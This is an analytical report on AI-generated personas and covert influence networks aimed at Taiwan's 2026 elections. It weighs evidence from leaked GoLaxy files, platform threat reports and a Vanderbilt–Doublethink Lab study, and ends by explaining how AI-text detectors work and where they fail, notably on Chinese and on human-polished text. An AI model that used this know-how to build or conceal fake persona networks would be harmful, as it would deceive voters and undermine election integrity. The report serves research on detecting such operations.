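On December 27, 2025, the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that China had used AI to intervene in Taiwan's 2024 election, citing the GoLaxy files. According to a *Taipei Times* editorial, it named the 2026 local elections and the 2028 presidential election as likely future targets. Experts told the *Yomiuri* to expect more intense efforts as Beijing tried to prevent President Lai's re-election in 2028. This forecast was reasonable given China's record in Taiwan, but most of the dated files are from 2023 or earlier.

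The editorial stated as fact that GoLaxy had used a network of AI-generated bots to weaken candidates in 2024, a claim the *Times* had been unable to establish. It called for new legislation against misinformation, better technology and more media education. Tom Wilson, a governance specialist in Taipei, later argued in the *Taipei Times* that volunteers and fact-checkers could not keep answering such operations one by one. He wanted the government to pay for more of the work, and repeated a practitioner's warning that Taiwan might otherwise be left "doing autopsies" after the damage.

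Some later coverage presented the forecast as an actual event. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections*, describes the harm as having happened or happening now. It bases this on the leaked documents and the government's concern, neither of which identifies a fake account in the 2026 campaign.

Showing that someone used GoLaxy's system in Taiwan's local elections requires more than showing that GoLaxy built it. The system would have to work on the platforms Taiwanese people use, which in 2026 included Threads. GoLaxy's account-management slides list Facebook, Instagram and LINE, among other platforms, but not Threads, possibly just because the slides are old. A client would also have to order a campaign for the elections, and investigators would have to connect particular accounts to that order or to GoLaxy's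 staff or equipment.

GoLaxy could probably do more in 2026 than the files show. Language models had improved greatly, and the company had begun using DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, on its public platform. The leak may also have made its operators more careful, so a failure to find GoLaxy's accounts would not prove that there were none. But better AI was also available to GoLaxy's competitors and to anyone in Taiwan who wanted to run fake accounts. As these tools become more common, an AI-made face or a fluent post becomes weaker evidence of who is behind an account.

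James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese information operations, considers GoLaxy important and deeply tied to China's security apparatus, but he told the *Times* that the question was whether the Chinese "can actually do the things they say they can". One way to investigate is to look for accounts with the same contacts or habits as the four that Doublethink Lab identified. One of the four was still active when the lab published its analysis.

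## Networks found between January and October 2026

Between January and October 2026, investigators reported several covert operations aimed at Taiwanese users. They traced none of them to GoLaxy. In most cases they named only a country, and the one company they identified was a marketing firm in a Chinese port city. Some of the operations used AI, mostly to write text or make pictures.

### The prompt in the content farm

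In February, a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found a line from an AI prompt in a post by a Chinese content farm. The prompt was an instruction to rewrite the article in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, keep the history accurate and hold the length to 500 words. According to Jao, the line disappeared within two minutes of publication but remained in the post's editing history.

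In this case researchers had the operator's own instructions, whereas they usually have to guess from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Jao considers the prompt better evidence of an interest in Taiwan than traditional characters alone, because readers in Hong Kong, Macau and elsewhere also use those characters. The quick correction suggests someone was checking posts after they went up.

Only one such post was found, and there are no figures for how many people read it or how many other articles the farm produced in the same way. The prompt mentions no party or candidate, and it asks for historical accuracy, which would be odd in a request for disinformation. The farm may have wanted Taiwanese readers only for the advertising money. The prompt therefore shows that a Chinese content farm used AI to write for Taiwan, but not that the state was involved.

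### Meta's March report

The network in Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) was larger and more openly political. Meta took action against 154 Facebook accounts, 23 Pages and one Instagram account. About 93,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The operators promoted Beijing's positions, criticised the DPP and spent around $15,000 on advertising.

The operators presented some of the Pages, such as Taiwan Gossip Net and New Generation Rebellion, as the work of Taiwanese volunteers, and invited people to send in anonymous complaints about public affairs. Real Taiwanese people could then supply the material, which would have spared the operators some of the language mistakes that gave away earlier networks. The network also had its own websites and an Android app.

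The operators connected through proxies, relay servers that made their traffic appear to come from Taiwan, but Meta traced the network to China. It did not publish the technical evidence, but a platform can see logins, devices and payments that outside researchers cannot. The operators paid for the advertisements mostly in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. Meta thought this was probably an attempt to look legitimate, although paying in yuan seems unlikely to help an account pass as Taiwanese.

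Meta did not name an organisation behind the network, although in the same report it attributed a Russian operation with high confidence to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator. It also described in detail how a Pakistani military network used AI to invent journalists and write comments, but mentioned no AI in the Taiwanese case. That supports Jao's view that people coordinated this network by hand.

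The 93,000 followers are the best available measure of its audience, but a rough one. Some followers may have been fake accounts, and the advertisements may have reached many people who never followed a Page.

Facebook pages that collect complaints were already under suspicion in Taiwan. TaiwanPlus' *Facebook Pages Used to Spread Election Disinformation* describes reports that Chinese content farms were running a number of them, and that some companies took over Taiwanese pages from bases in places like Hong Kong. Some analysts told the broadcaster that such pages are run mainly for advertising revenue and are only sometimes used for politics.

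### Comments on Cheng's visit to China

Cheng Li-wun, the KMT's chair, made a controversial visit to China in the second week of April. Taiwanese internet users noticed that posts about the trip were filling with hundreds of spam comments. According to *Digital Rights Report*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, the accounts looked suspicious because they had profile pictures resembling real women and no personal history, and most had names that began with "M" and ended in a string of numbers.

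Names like these are typical of accounts created in bulk. The evidence that AI wrote the comments is weaker. HRIC points to stiff wording that ignored the context, but machine translation or a hurried worker with a list of stock phrases could produce the same wording. By 2026 a good language model would probably have written better comments.

HRIC blames the Chinese Communist Party and says most of the accounts could be traced to China and Pakistan. The Pakistani accounts may not have had Pakistani operators. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stockpiled for later use. If the April accounts came from a similar supplier, their location would show where they were made but not who bought them. HRIC gives no evidence of a state order, and a Taiwanese supporter of Cheng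 would also have a reason to drown out a discussion.

### Wubianjie and its lifestyle pages

Also in April, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) published an investigation of Wubianjie Group, a digital marketing company in Qinhuangdao, Hebei province. Wubianjie runs hundreds of Facebook pages about health, celebrities and inspirational quotes. The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026) reports that these pages publish political posts at important moments, then return to their usual subjects.

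One of them, "50 Plus Healthy Life", offers health advice to older Taiwanese readers. In March 2026, shortly after the United States joined Israel's military action against Iran, it published a long post arguing that Iran only had to inflict enough losses to weaken American resolve, not defeat the United States. Chinese state media had been making much the same argument. The post later disappeared, but a screenshot survives. The post contained no obvious falsehood for a fact-checker to correct and did not mention Taiwan's elections, though Taiwanese readers might have drawn conclusions from it about how far they could rely on American help.

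The company's size is uncertain because the main figures come from its self-introduction on the website of the university where its chief executive studied. It claimed 163 editorial staff and 761 Facebook pages with 61 million followers, plus 460 partner pages with another 46 million. Facebook had only about 17.3 million users in Taiwan in late 2025, so the totals must count many people more than once or include large audiences elsewhere. Wubianjie also publishes in Japanese and English. It sells advertising, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. None of the figures shows how many Taiwanese people saw a political post.

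The evidence tying the pages to the company is stronger. In 2024 Wang, whose team later found the AI prompt, studied a page called "Classic Quotes" that had switched from life advice to politics during that year's presidential campaign. His team traced the accounts managing it to internet addresses in Hebei, although the page gave its location as Hong Kong. Internet addresses can be misleading, but someone posing as a Hong Kong resident would have little reason to fake one in Hebei. Laixiu Media, which paid for the page, had the same registered address as Wubianjie, and RSF found that the two companies shared a website.

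Wubianjie's ties to the state are less clear. In 2020 the city's state broadcaster announced a partnership with the company, and four months later officials from the province's propaganda department and internet regulator visited its offices. Wang told RSF that he believed the company had, at a minimum, "some form of tacit understanding with the authorities". The partnership and the visit make that plausible, but they do not show that anyone ordered the post about Iran.

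Much of what the company does is meant to make money. Its pages send readers to web novels, content farms and advertisements for erectile dysfunction medication. Political posts can attract clicks too, but an essay on American resolve on a health page is hard to explain by profit alone.

The company's legal representative also registered a firm in New Taipei City in 2023 and listed its main business as the wholesale of everyday goods and kitchen furniture. RSF found that its address was a business centre. Taiwanese officials saw the firm as preparation for influence operations on the island. It may equally have been a cheap way to get a local address for the advertising business, although that would not explain why the firm was registered as a wholesaler.

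Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported in 2025 that Wubianjie ran accounts on Threads and X in addition to Facebook. Wang traced one Threads post from September 2025 to an account linked to the company. The account presented a video from Hangzhou, China, as footage of bystanders ignoring a child who had collapsed on the Taipei metro. The post named no party, but it could still have left readers thinking less of their own society.

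RSF's findings, as The Online Citizen reports them, do not include any use of AI. The company has 163 editors, who could fill many pages without it.

### The June warnings

On June 20 a cybersecurity expert warned of coordinated fake posts on Facebook and suspected that they were a Chinese test run, meant to build networks that could manipulate information before the November elections. The headline of Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) is firmer than the expert's suspicion. Such predictions are hard to check in advance, because a political operator testing what spreads can look much like a spammer doing the same.

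NewsGuard gave more detail five days later, reporting that Lin had identified 294 Threads accounts that appeared in May and posed as attractive women in Taiwan who wanted to marry Taiwanese men. Their pictures were AI-generated or photographs of real Chinese and Taiwanese influencers. Seventy of the accounts had posted identical dating profiles. One praised Hsinchu rice noodles, a savoury dish, for their "sour and sweet" flavour.

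Most of the accounts hid their location. Of those that showed one, most were in China, with a few in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. The accounts were active during Chinese office hours, with a break at lunchtime. Lin also found 90 occasions on which several accounts posted similar material at the same moment, which suggests automation. Both patterns are consistent with office workers using scheduling software, but less so with an AI running the accounts by itself, which would not need a lunch break.

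None of the accounts had posted anything political by June 24. Lin argues that they had a political purpose, largely because of their names. About 40 per cent (118 of the 294) had handles made up of an animal and a long number, such as @giraffe.6804250. A network that attacked the DPP in February 2026 had used the same pattern. NewsGuard had already identified some of the other accounts as pro-China bots. There was also a precedent in the 2025 recall campaign, when fake dating accounts opposed the DPP's camp.

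But handles in the same style may only mean that two customers bought from the same supplier. Fake profiles of women looking for husbands are also a standard tool of fraud. Lin mentions a Chinese-run romance scam that Graphika reported in March. It used AI-enhanced dating profiles to take money from older American men and had no political content. The 176 accounts without the animal names could belong to a scam, a political operation or a business that sells accounts to both. Lin acknowledged that NewsGuard could not definitively link the network to the Chinese government, though her headline states that its purpose was to influence the election.

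The story reached Russia in early July. *Война войной, а обед по расписанию. Китайские авторы прокололись на мелочах* (Antipov, 2026) summarised it under a line about "300 bots" working to a schedule. The title begins with a Russian saying that lunch is served on time even in war. The 300 bots are NewsGuard's 294 accounts, rounded up, so a tally of the year's networks should count them once. The word "bots" also goes further than the evidence, because the accounts' lunch breaks suggest that people were running them.

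### How others used AI by the summer

Meta's August report, which mainly covers action it took in the first half of 2026, describes no influence network from China. This is weak evidence that there was little such activity in the spring, because Meta describes only selected cases and may remove fake accounts as spam without tying them to an influence operation. Meta did not reply to NewsGuard's questions about the dating accounts.

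The report is more useful as a guide to how such operations used AI elsewhere. Meta found that every influence network it described used generative AI. Some used it for little more than profile pictures. A Russian network invented experts, with matching photographs, biographies and videos in which they spoke to the camera. An Israeli company connected its fake accounts to an AI service that wrote relevant comments automatically. Meta had not yet seen extensive use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps without supervision.

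An automated commenter is closer to AI running the accounts than anything investigators had documented in Taiwan by then. It also shows that a private company had access to the technology. Meta still found these networks mainly through their behaviour and technical traces.

AI companies can sometimes see more than the platforms, because operators type their requests directly into the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who asked in simplified Chinese for posts opposing new data centres in the United States, written in the voices of various Americans. OpenAI judged that the users probably belonged to a private technology company working for a Chinese provincial government. If OpenAI is right, people at a Chinese contractor were using AI to write as invented foreigners, which is close to what the November study would describe,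 although this operation was not aimed at Taiwan.

### Ordinary posts first, politics later

By the summer of 2026, posting about harmless subjects before turning to politics was a familiar tactic. Taiwanese officials had described it to Taiwan's Central News Agency in 2024, and the National Security Bureau described it again in 2025. Pro-Cheng YouTube channels also switched to politics that year. Jerry Yu of Doublethink Lab told Lin in June that fake accounts usually appear about six months before an election, seem apolitical while they gather an audience, and then use that audience when something important happens. So if the *Times* story of November reported anything new, it was the number of accounts, their use of AI or the evidence for who ran them.

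The harmless phase attracts people who would never follow a political page, and it gives an account a history that makes it look less suspicious. Operators can also buy that history, so an old account with years of genuine posts may have a new owner. In 2021 a Wubianjie subsidiary offered 2,000 yen a day for a Japanese Twitter account with more than 10,000 followers, according to The Online Citizen.

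Operators elsewhere do the same. Meta's August report includes a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, that built its audience with patriotic advertisements before introducing political posts. Another network, from Russia, prepared Pages months before Hungary's election by filling them with legitimate news. Ordinary people may well also switch from everyday topics to local politics as an election approaches.

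Investigators who catch a network early have to argue about what it was going to do. NewsGuard faced this problem in June, and Taiwan's government faced it in November with the nearly 2,700 accounts that Reuters reported it had flagged to Meta. Removing accounts before they turn political may prevent harm, but investigators then can't find out whether the accounts would have turned political.

### The National Security Bureau's count

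In October the National Security Bureau told lawmakers that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48 per cent from 1.69 million a year earlier. That is more than 9,000 items a day, and the total already exceeded the bureau's count of 2.3 million for all of 2025. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the bureau accused Beijing of stepping up its operations before the vote.

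An "item" here is one piece of online content that the bureau considers false or disputed and attributes to China, not an account, a campaign or a viewer. If a content farm publishes a false story about food safety and 500 fake accounts each paste it under a different Facebook post, the total could rise by one or by 501, depending on whether the bureau counts copies. The number of people who see an item doesn't affect the total, so a video with a million views might add only one.

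The total is harder to interpret because it includes "disputed" information. A claim that the government has mismanaged energy policy, for example, may be a matter of opinion rather than a falsehood like a forged document. The bureau said the material concentrated on energy, food security, defence and the images of particular candidates, which Taiwanese people already argue about.

The origin of content can be ambiguous too. Reuters and the Taipei research group IORG found that Chinese state media increasingly promote Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and politicians with links to the KMT. If a Chinese outlet reposts a Taiwanese influencer's video, it adds to the audience for an opinion that came from Taiwan. It may be fair to count the repost as Chinese, but that does not mean China created the influencer.

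As with the bureau's earlier counts, part of the 48 per cent rise may come from better detection or a wider search. AI also makes it easy to produce many versions of one message, so the number of items can grow without many more people in Taiwan seeing them. The reported figures do not include views, the first thing needed to estimate influence.

The bureau said China was using AI to make videos and to collect information on Taiwanese affairs, candidates' policies and polls, and that this information then shaped China's operations. GoLaxy had already done something similar in its weekly report of December 2023, so the claim is credible. But the bureau's total does not separate AI-made items from the rest, and the public cannot check the intelligence behind it.

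## The Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab study of November 2026

Whereas the National Security Bureau had counted posts, researchers at Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab examined the accounts behind similar posts and tried to work out whether people or software were writing them. Their findings reached the public through Julian Barnes's article in the *Times*. The Indian news agency ANI summarised it on election day, and Webindia123 carried the summary. Both the article and the summary give some detail about the kinds of account but much less about how the researchers identified them.

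### How the study worked

The team learned that GoLaxy was developing tools for Chinese disinformation operations that use AI, and then began looking for such operations. This may have influenced the results, because researchers looking for Chinese operations will probably begin with posts that favour China and find fewer fake accounts that belong to a Taiwanese party or a company.

The findings concern activity in October and November 2026. Because the *Times* article appeared on November 24, the researchers had less than eight weeks of posts from that period, and none from the last days of the campaign. Some of the accounts had been active for months, so the team must also have read older posts.

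The only platforms Webindia123 names are Instagram and Threads. Far more people in Taiwan use Facebook and YouTube, and earlier campaigns relied on them. A study of Instagram and Threads alone would miss any accounts that stayed on the older platforms.

The team searched for suspicious accounts with a tool developed at Vanderbilt that checks for differences in language patterns, tone and word choice between human users and automated accounts. In December 2025, however, the Taipei Times cited a person in Taiwan's AI industry who thought it nearly impossible to identify AI-generated characters on social media. If that is right, the tool would mostly catch the less convincing accounts, but the remark may apply better to a reader looking at one profile than to software that can compare thousands of posts.

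Outside researchers also have less help than they used to. In a conversation published by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, Benson and Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher, discussed how detection had become harder as platforms cut back the teams that look for manipulation.

The researchers reported traditional, hybrid and AI-powered inauthentic activity. ANI's summary does not define these categories. The plainest reading is that people do all the work in traditional activity, AI does most of it in AI-powered activity, and hybrid activity combines the two. Even on that reading, "AI-powered" could mean that software decided what to post and when, or that a person asked a chatbot for 50 posts and pasted them in. AI would have run the account only in the first case.

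Webindia123 gives no figures for the study, including how many accounts the team examined, how many it judged fake, how these divided among the three categories, followers, views or the tool's error rate. Two hundred fake accounts would be alarming in a sample of 500 but a small part of the conversation in a sample of 500,000, unless their posts spread unusually far. The "AI personas" in the headlines could be most of the accounts or only a handful, since there is no breakdown by category.

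CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports a count of suspected China-linked Threads accounts that Doublethink Lab published on December 4. That count may not cover the same accounts as the November study, so it should not be taken as the study's sample size.

### Attackers and false friends of the DPP

Some of the accounts directly accused the DPP of corruption and ineffective government. Many real voters held the same opinion, so evidence that these accounts were fake has to come from how they wrote or behaved.

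Other accounts appeared to support the DPP's administration but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's messages. For example, an account with a DPP banner could quote a pro-China post claiming that the United States will abandon Taiwan, and add an angry reply. This would show the claim to people who would never follow the pro-China account. The platform's software may also treat the argument as a sign of interest and show the original post to more people.

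But sincere DPP supporters do this every day. They quote posts they dislike to argue with them, which spreads those posts. A fake account that praises the DPP might also belong to someone who wants the DPP to win. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need a pattern, such as a group of supposed DPP supporters who kept replying to the same few pro-China accounts within minutes of each post. ANI's summary does not describe the pattern that persuaded the team, which makes this the hardest of the findings to assess.

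It is also the easiest to misuse. People like the politician in Chew's article, who dismiss real DPP supporters as paid propagandists, have a better excuse when they can cite news that some apparent supporters are fake.

### Cyberborgs

The researchers used the word "cyberborg" for accounts that combined AI-generated images with content from human operators. Researchers had long used the similar word "cyborg" for accounts in which a person and a program share the posting, but a person may do everything on a cyberborg account except make the images.

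It makes sense for an operator to use AI for the pictures and leave the political writing to a person who knows Taiwan, if one is available. The fake Facebook profiles that Graphika exposed in 2023 used other people's photographs, and anyone who finds the original photograph can show that the profile is fake. A newly generated face has no original to find. Writing about a city council race is harder to automate, because a post with the wrong nickname for a local politician might reveal that the account is fake.

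The combination is also a problem for the Vanderbilt tool, which looks for automated language and should classify the posts as human if a person wrote them. The team therefore probably recognised the cyberborgs by other signs, such as the pictures. AI-made pictures are weak evidence on their own, because many real people post them too.

Some of the accounts posted during regular business hours, a sign that people may have been managing them. The BBC and *The Reporter*, a Taiwanese news outlet, found the same pattern in a separate investigation of accounts spreading deepfake videos, according to 洪 (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. Experts who spoke to the BBC saw it as a sign of professional staff. An operator could also set a program to post only during those hours, but would have little reason to do so unless they were worried about looking automated.

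The study's own evidence suggests that at least some of the accounts were not run by AI. They are AI personas in the sense that AI made their faces, but a person keeping working hours seems to have decided what they said about the DPP.

### From everyday subjects to politics

One group of accounts spent months publishing provocative AI-generated images on Instagram, then began to introduce politics on Threads as the elections approached. Some of the images were sexually suggestive, according to the summary line of Barnes's article.

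ANI does not trace the history of any single account, but an invented example can illustrate the steps. In June an operator opens an Instagram account for "Nina" and posts an AI-made picture of her beside a swimming pool every other day. By September she has 8,000 followers. The operator then uses the Instagram login to open a Threads account with the same name and picture, and some of the followers join her there. Nina's first Threads posts are about bubble tea and a Korean singer. In late October she complains about her rent. In early November she adds that the DPP has had years to do something about it, and a week before the vote she writes that people on both sides of the strait are one family.

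Instagram suits the first stage because pictures need no translation or knowledge of Taiwan. Threads suits the second because people go there to read and argue.

Many of Nina's 8,000 followers may be of no use to her operator, because posts about a swimming pool could also attract men in Brazil or Indonesia, who cannot vote in Taichung. Posts about breakfast shops would be more likely to attract Taiwanese voters, which may be why other accounts in the study posted about food. Without figures for where the followers lived, it is hard to know whether the months on Instagram produced an audience in Taiwan. Even followers elsewhere might help, though, because a profile with thousands of followers looks more trustworthy than one with 12.

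The researchers saw the change of subject as a deliberate effort to build credibility and attract followers. This is plausible, especially since YouTube channels had made a similar switch during the KMT leadership race of 2025. But most people's accounts contain posts about food and animals, so researchers who start with accounts that discussed politics in November and read their older posts will find plenty of them, whether or not the change was deliberate.

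ANI's summary does not include two useful comparisons. One is with real Taiwanese users who also started posting about politics in October, as many people do before an election. The other is with accounts that published the same sort of AI-made pictures but never mentioned politics. If 15 out of 1,000 accounts posting such pictures turned political, those 15 might belong to people with political opinions, but coincidence would be a poor explanation if 400 did so in the same week with similar messages.

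Benson said the campaign showed considerable patience, because its organisers developed synthetic identities over long periods before using them for politics. This is risky for an operator, because the platform may delete an account at any time. If it deletes one that has posted for six months without a political message, the operator loses six months of work and has persuaded nobody. The operator would lose almost no work if the account had attacked the DPP on its first day and then been deleted.

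AI reduces the cost of running fake personas. One employee with an image generator could supply daily pictures of dozens of invented women, who would not need to be paid and would not age between photographs. Benson also said that AI was making it easier to create convincing identities that could establish credibility within social networks. Building credibility still takes time, because an account can't gain a six-month history of replies from real people overnight. This may be why the operators waited.

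A political operator could also have bought the Nina account in October from a seller who cared only about its follower count. In that case, the months of pictures would be evidence of how the market for accounts works, not of a long-term plan for Taiwan's elections. A sudden change in posting hours or language might reveal a sale.

The Instagram accounts resemble the 294 dating profiles that Lin found on Threads in June. Both sets used pictures of attractive women and appeared months before the vote. The dating profiles advertised for husbands on Threads, while the accounts in the November study first built their audience on Instagram. Comparing account names could show whether the two sets overlapped.

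The *Times* also noted similarities to earlier interference campaigns in other countries, such as using entertainment feeds to circulate political messages. ANI does not name the countries. The comparison makes a deliberate plan more believable, since organisers elsewhere evidently thought the method worthwhile. But it is not specific evidence of Chinese involvement, because Russian operators and marketing companies selling web novels have also built audiences with harmless material.

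Blending politics into ordinary content was already a familiar tactic in Taiwan, though Webindia123 presents it as a shift in China's operations. Combining AI-made women on Instagram with human-written political posts on Threads seems newer.

### No sign of messages tailored to individuals

The team did not establish that anyone was sending tailored messages to people with particular views, which was the ability in the GoLaxy documents that had worried the Vanderbilt researchers most. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (August 2025) said the discovery "significantly changes how experts understand propaganda". The accounts of November 2026 look more like older propaganda, though their images are better.

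Warnings about tailored messages had continued until shortly before the study. In August 2026 Goldstein said Chinese operations had moved from posing as Americans on divisive issues to using AI personas to target individuals, according to 洪 (2026), *美專家：中國利用AI虛擬人物對個人進行認知戰 植入思想和意識形態*, a Taiwanese summary of a report in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. In October Taiwanese security officials went further, claiming that China was using systems such as GoLaxy's to mass-produce personas and accounts for "personalised persuasion" in Taiwan's elections, according to SETN's *習近平伸手介選／中共AI滲透網路社群 養生帳號暗藏反轉「洗腦」危機*.

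The officials may have had intelligence that the researchers lacked. Tailored messages are also difficult to recognise from outside. A researcher who sees a persona complain about rents cannot tell whether the operator chose the subject for a particular reader. To establish that, the researcher would need a record of whom the persona talked to and evidence that its subject or tone changed with each person. Private messages would not show up in a search of public posts.

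Good imitation could also make the personas harder to detect. The *Yomiuri* report that the Taipei Times summarised describes a GoLaxy system that studies people's values and way of speaking, including dialect expressions, and invents a character with similar traits. If the system worked as described, its characters would write like the people around them, and such characters would be the hardest to detect with a tool based on word choice.

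The study is only modest evidence that tailored messaging was absent, but it does mean that the researchers best placed to confirm the officials' claim did not publicly support it. The team deserves credit for reporting this result, because Vanderbilt had spent more than a year warning about this technology, and finding it in use in Taiwan would have been a much bigger story.

ANI also does not report a link between any of the accounts and GoLaxy, whose tools had prompted the research. The accounts could be the work of another contractor or an office with an image generator and no special software.

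### How firmly the study points to China

Barnes's article describes the accounts as believed to be under the control of groups aligned with the Chinese government. This is weaker than saying that the government ran them. A group "aligned" with Beijing could be a contractor that an official pays, a company hoping to please officials, nationalists acting on their own, or a Taiwanese organisation that favours unification.

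The reported evidence is mainly the accounts' posts, which supported China and unification, attacked the DPP or boosted pro-China accounts. Support for unification is stronger evidence of Chinese backing than complaints about corruption, because few people in Taiwan want unification soon and a Taiwanese candidate would gain little by paying someone to promote it. But even posts that might help China don't show who pays for the accounts. ANI mentions no payments, login records or company names that would connect them to the Chinese state.

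The BBC and *The Reporter* gave more evidence for the accounts they investigated. According to 洪, they pointed to simplified characters in posts by supposedly Taiwanese users and to account locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. Those clues can't be applied to the Vanderbilt accounts unless someone shows that the same people ran both sets of accounts.

The published evidence that the personas were false is stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state was behind them. A Chinese link is still a reasonable suspicion, given the content and the record of earlier campaigns, and the Vanderbilt team may have evidence that did not fit into a newspaper article.

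### The two organisations

Vanderbilt is a private university in Nashville, Tennessee. Benson, whom ANI quotes on the study, is an associate professor of political science and Asian studies. Vanderbilt's *Special episode* (2025), a podcast about the GoLaxy documents, introduces him as a scholar who uses models to study security problems. It also mentions Goldstein's second role as special adviser to the university's chancellor on national security and strategic initiatives.

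The podcast's promotional text calls the GoLaxy research a "breakthrough", so Vanderbilt could enhance its reputation with further discoveries about Chinese AI propaganda, as any university could with a successful line of research. Goldstein's Pentagon background gives him relevant experience, but it may also incline him to see such accounts as a security threat before considering more ordinary explanations. These are good reasons to want the data, though not to reject the findings.

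Doublethink Lab, founded in 2019, had studied Chinese operations in Taiwan for several years. It presumably also contributed knowledge of local politics and slang that a team in Tennessee would find hard to match, although ANI does not explain how the partners divided the work. The lab's record on evidence is mixed. It was careful about tying accounts to GoLaxy, but its analyst Jerry Yu was less cautious when he credited the pro-Cheng videos with Cheng Li-wun's victory.

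ANI does not say who paid for the study. Readers would want to know if an American or Taiwanese government body did, particularly because the study is about interference by a rival government. Such funding would not make the results wrong.

The lab's best-known political connection is Puma Shen, who chaired it when it published *Deafening Whispers*, its study of the 2020 election. He entered the legislature for the DPP in February 2024, and by November 2026 he was the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei. The *Times* published the 2026 study four days before the mayoral election, and some of the accounts in the study were attacking his party.

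News of Chinese accounts attacking the DPP could help Shen, a longtime critic of Beijing, by winning the party sympathy or making genuine criticism of it look suspect. The lab's staff might also want a former colleague to win. Such a preference can affect research without anyone being dishonest, for example by influencing which accounts people check first or how long they look for an innocent explanation.

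This matters most for the accounts that appeared to support the DPP. The simplest explanation for a fake account that praises a party is that someone is helping that party, but the researchers concluded that these accounts were helping Beijing. They may be right, but a KMT supporter could fairly ask whether a lab with no ties to the DPP would have reached the same conclusion, and whether the team looked equally hard for fake accounts working for DPP candidates.

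The connection does not show that Shen had any part in the study or that the lab timed it to help him. It also has little bearing on whether a picture is AI-generated or whether an account moved from Instagram to Threads, since other researchers could check both. Vanderbilt developed the language tool, and the university has no comparable tie to a Taiwanese party. It is also unsurprising that someone who studied Chinese influence operations would join the DPP, the party most worried about them.

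Shen was also among the main subjects of the deepfakes that the BBC and *The Reporter* investigated, including a widely shared one that put his face on a man taking drugs, according to 洪. Shen denied the claim and took legal action. A Taiwanese lab studying fake accounts in this election could hardly have avoided material about its former chair. But it could publish the account names and the reasons for each judgement, so that researchers unconnected to him could repeat the work.

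## How an account is judged to be AI-run and tied to China

To call an account a Chinese AI persona, an investigator has to conclude both that software writes the posts or runs the account and that someone in China controls it. The evidence for AI use comes mostly from the language and timing of the posts, while most of the evidence for Chinese control comes from outside the posts. Neither conclusion supports the other, because people in Taipei can use the same chatbots as people in Fuzhou, and a Chinese operator may write every post without AI.

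### How software scores a post

A classifier here is a program that sorts posts into those written by people and those written by AI. The public description of the Vanderbilt tool is too brief to judge the tool by, so studies of similar programs are the best guide to what it can do.

The simplest classifiers count features of the text. Some features reflect word choice, such as contractions, adverbs and "I". Others reflect tone, such as emojis, insults and verbs like "think" and "feel", or regularity, such as how often words repeat. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared 11,000 English tweets that people had written before March 2022 with AI-generated tweets on the same eleven subjects, including Brexit and abortion. Ordinary chatbots wrote longer, more repetitive tweets than people did, used many more emojis and hashtags, and rarely mentioned another user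 or added a link.

Two invented posts illustrate this. One reads, "Rents in Taichung keep rising, and many young people feel anxious about their future." The other reads, "rent up AGAIN. landlord says its because of the new lift. the lift is broken". A classifier would probably give the first a higher AI score because it is tidy and general, but many careful people write that way too.

Other detectors measure how predictable a post's wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. The detector runs the post through its own language model, calculates how likely each word was given the words before it, and averages the results. Researchers can also train a language model on thousands of labelled posts without specifying which patterns to look for. This is usually the most accurate method, but it is hard to tell why the program flagged a particular post.

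Whichever method it uses, the program gives each post a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI posts but also wrongly flags more posts written by real people.

### Accuracy, and the trouble with Chinese

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to the Taiwanese case. Two AI models imitated real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, replying at the same points in discussions where those users had replied. Detectors then had to tell the imitations from the originals. The researchers measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen AI post as more likely to be AI-written than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

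Their best detector scored 0.97 overall, and one that used a fixed list of language features scored 0.86. But the best detector scored only 0.73 in Chinese, compared with at least 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages. A detector that other researchers had trained on a different set of social media posts scored 0.44 in Chinese, which is worse than random guessing.

*C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons why methods built for English work poorly on Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, its meanings depend heavily on context, and writers use many idioms and informal abbreviations. The lack of spaces can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese also lacks them and the best detector scored 0.94 on Japanese. The Chinese posts in the test may also have been unusual in some way.

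Better training data should help detection. Qing and colleagues assembled 128,610 human and AI texts in Chinese, and the detectors they trained on these texts also worked on output from AI models that were not in the training data. The collection includes news in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, but news articles are very different from everyday Threads posts. Results varied widely with the subject and the AI model, and text from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was particularly hard to detect.

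AI-written text is also harder to detect when people and AI share an account's writing. For *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six AI models extend, fill in or rewrite 5,000 Chinese texts written by people. Detectors' average AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 12% lower on these jointly written texts than on texts that AI had continued from a short human opening, and the worst-affected detector's AUC was 44% lower. One detector scored 0.98 on the AI continuations but 0.67 on human drafts that AI had only polished. It isn't obvious whether the polished drafts should count as AI-written, since a person had supplied all of the ideas and most of the structure.

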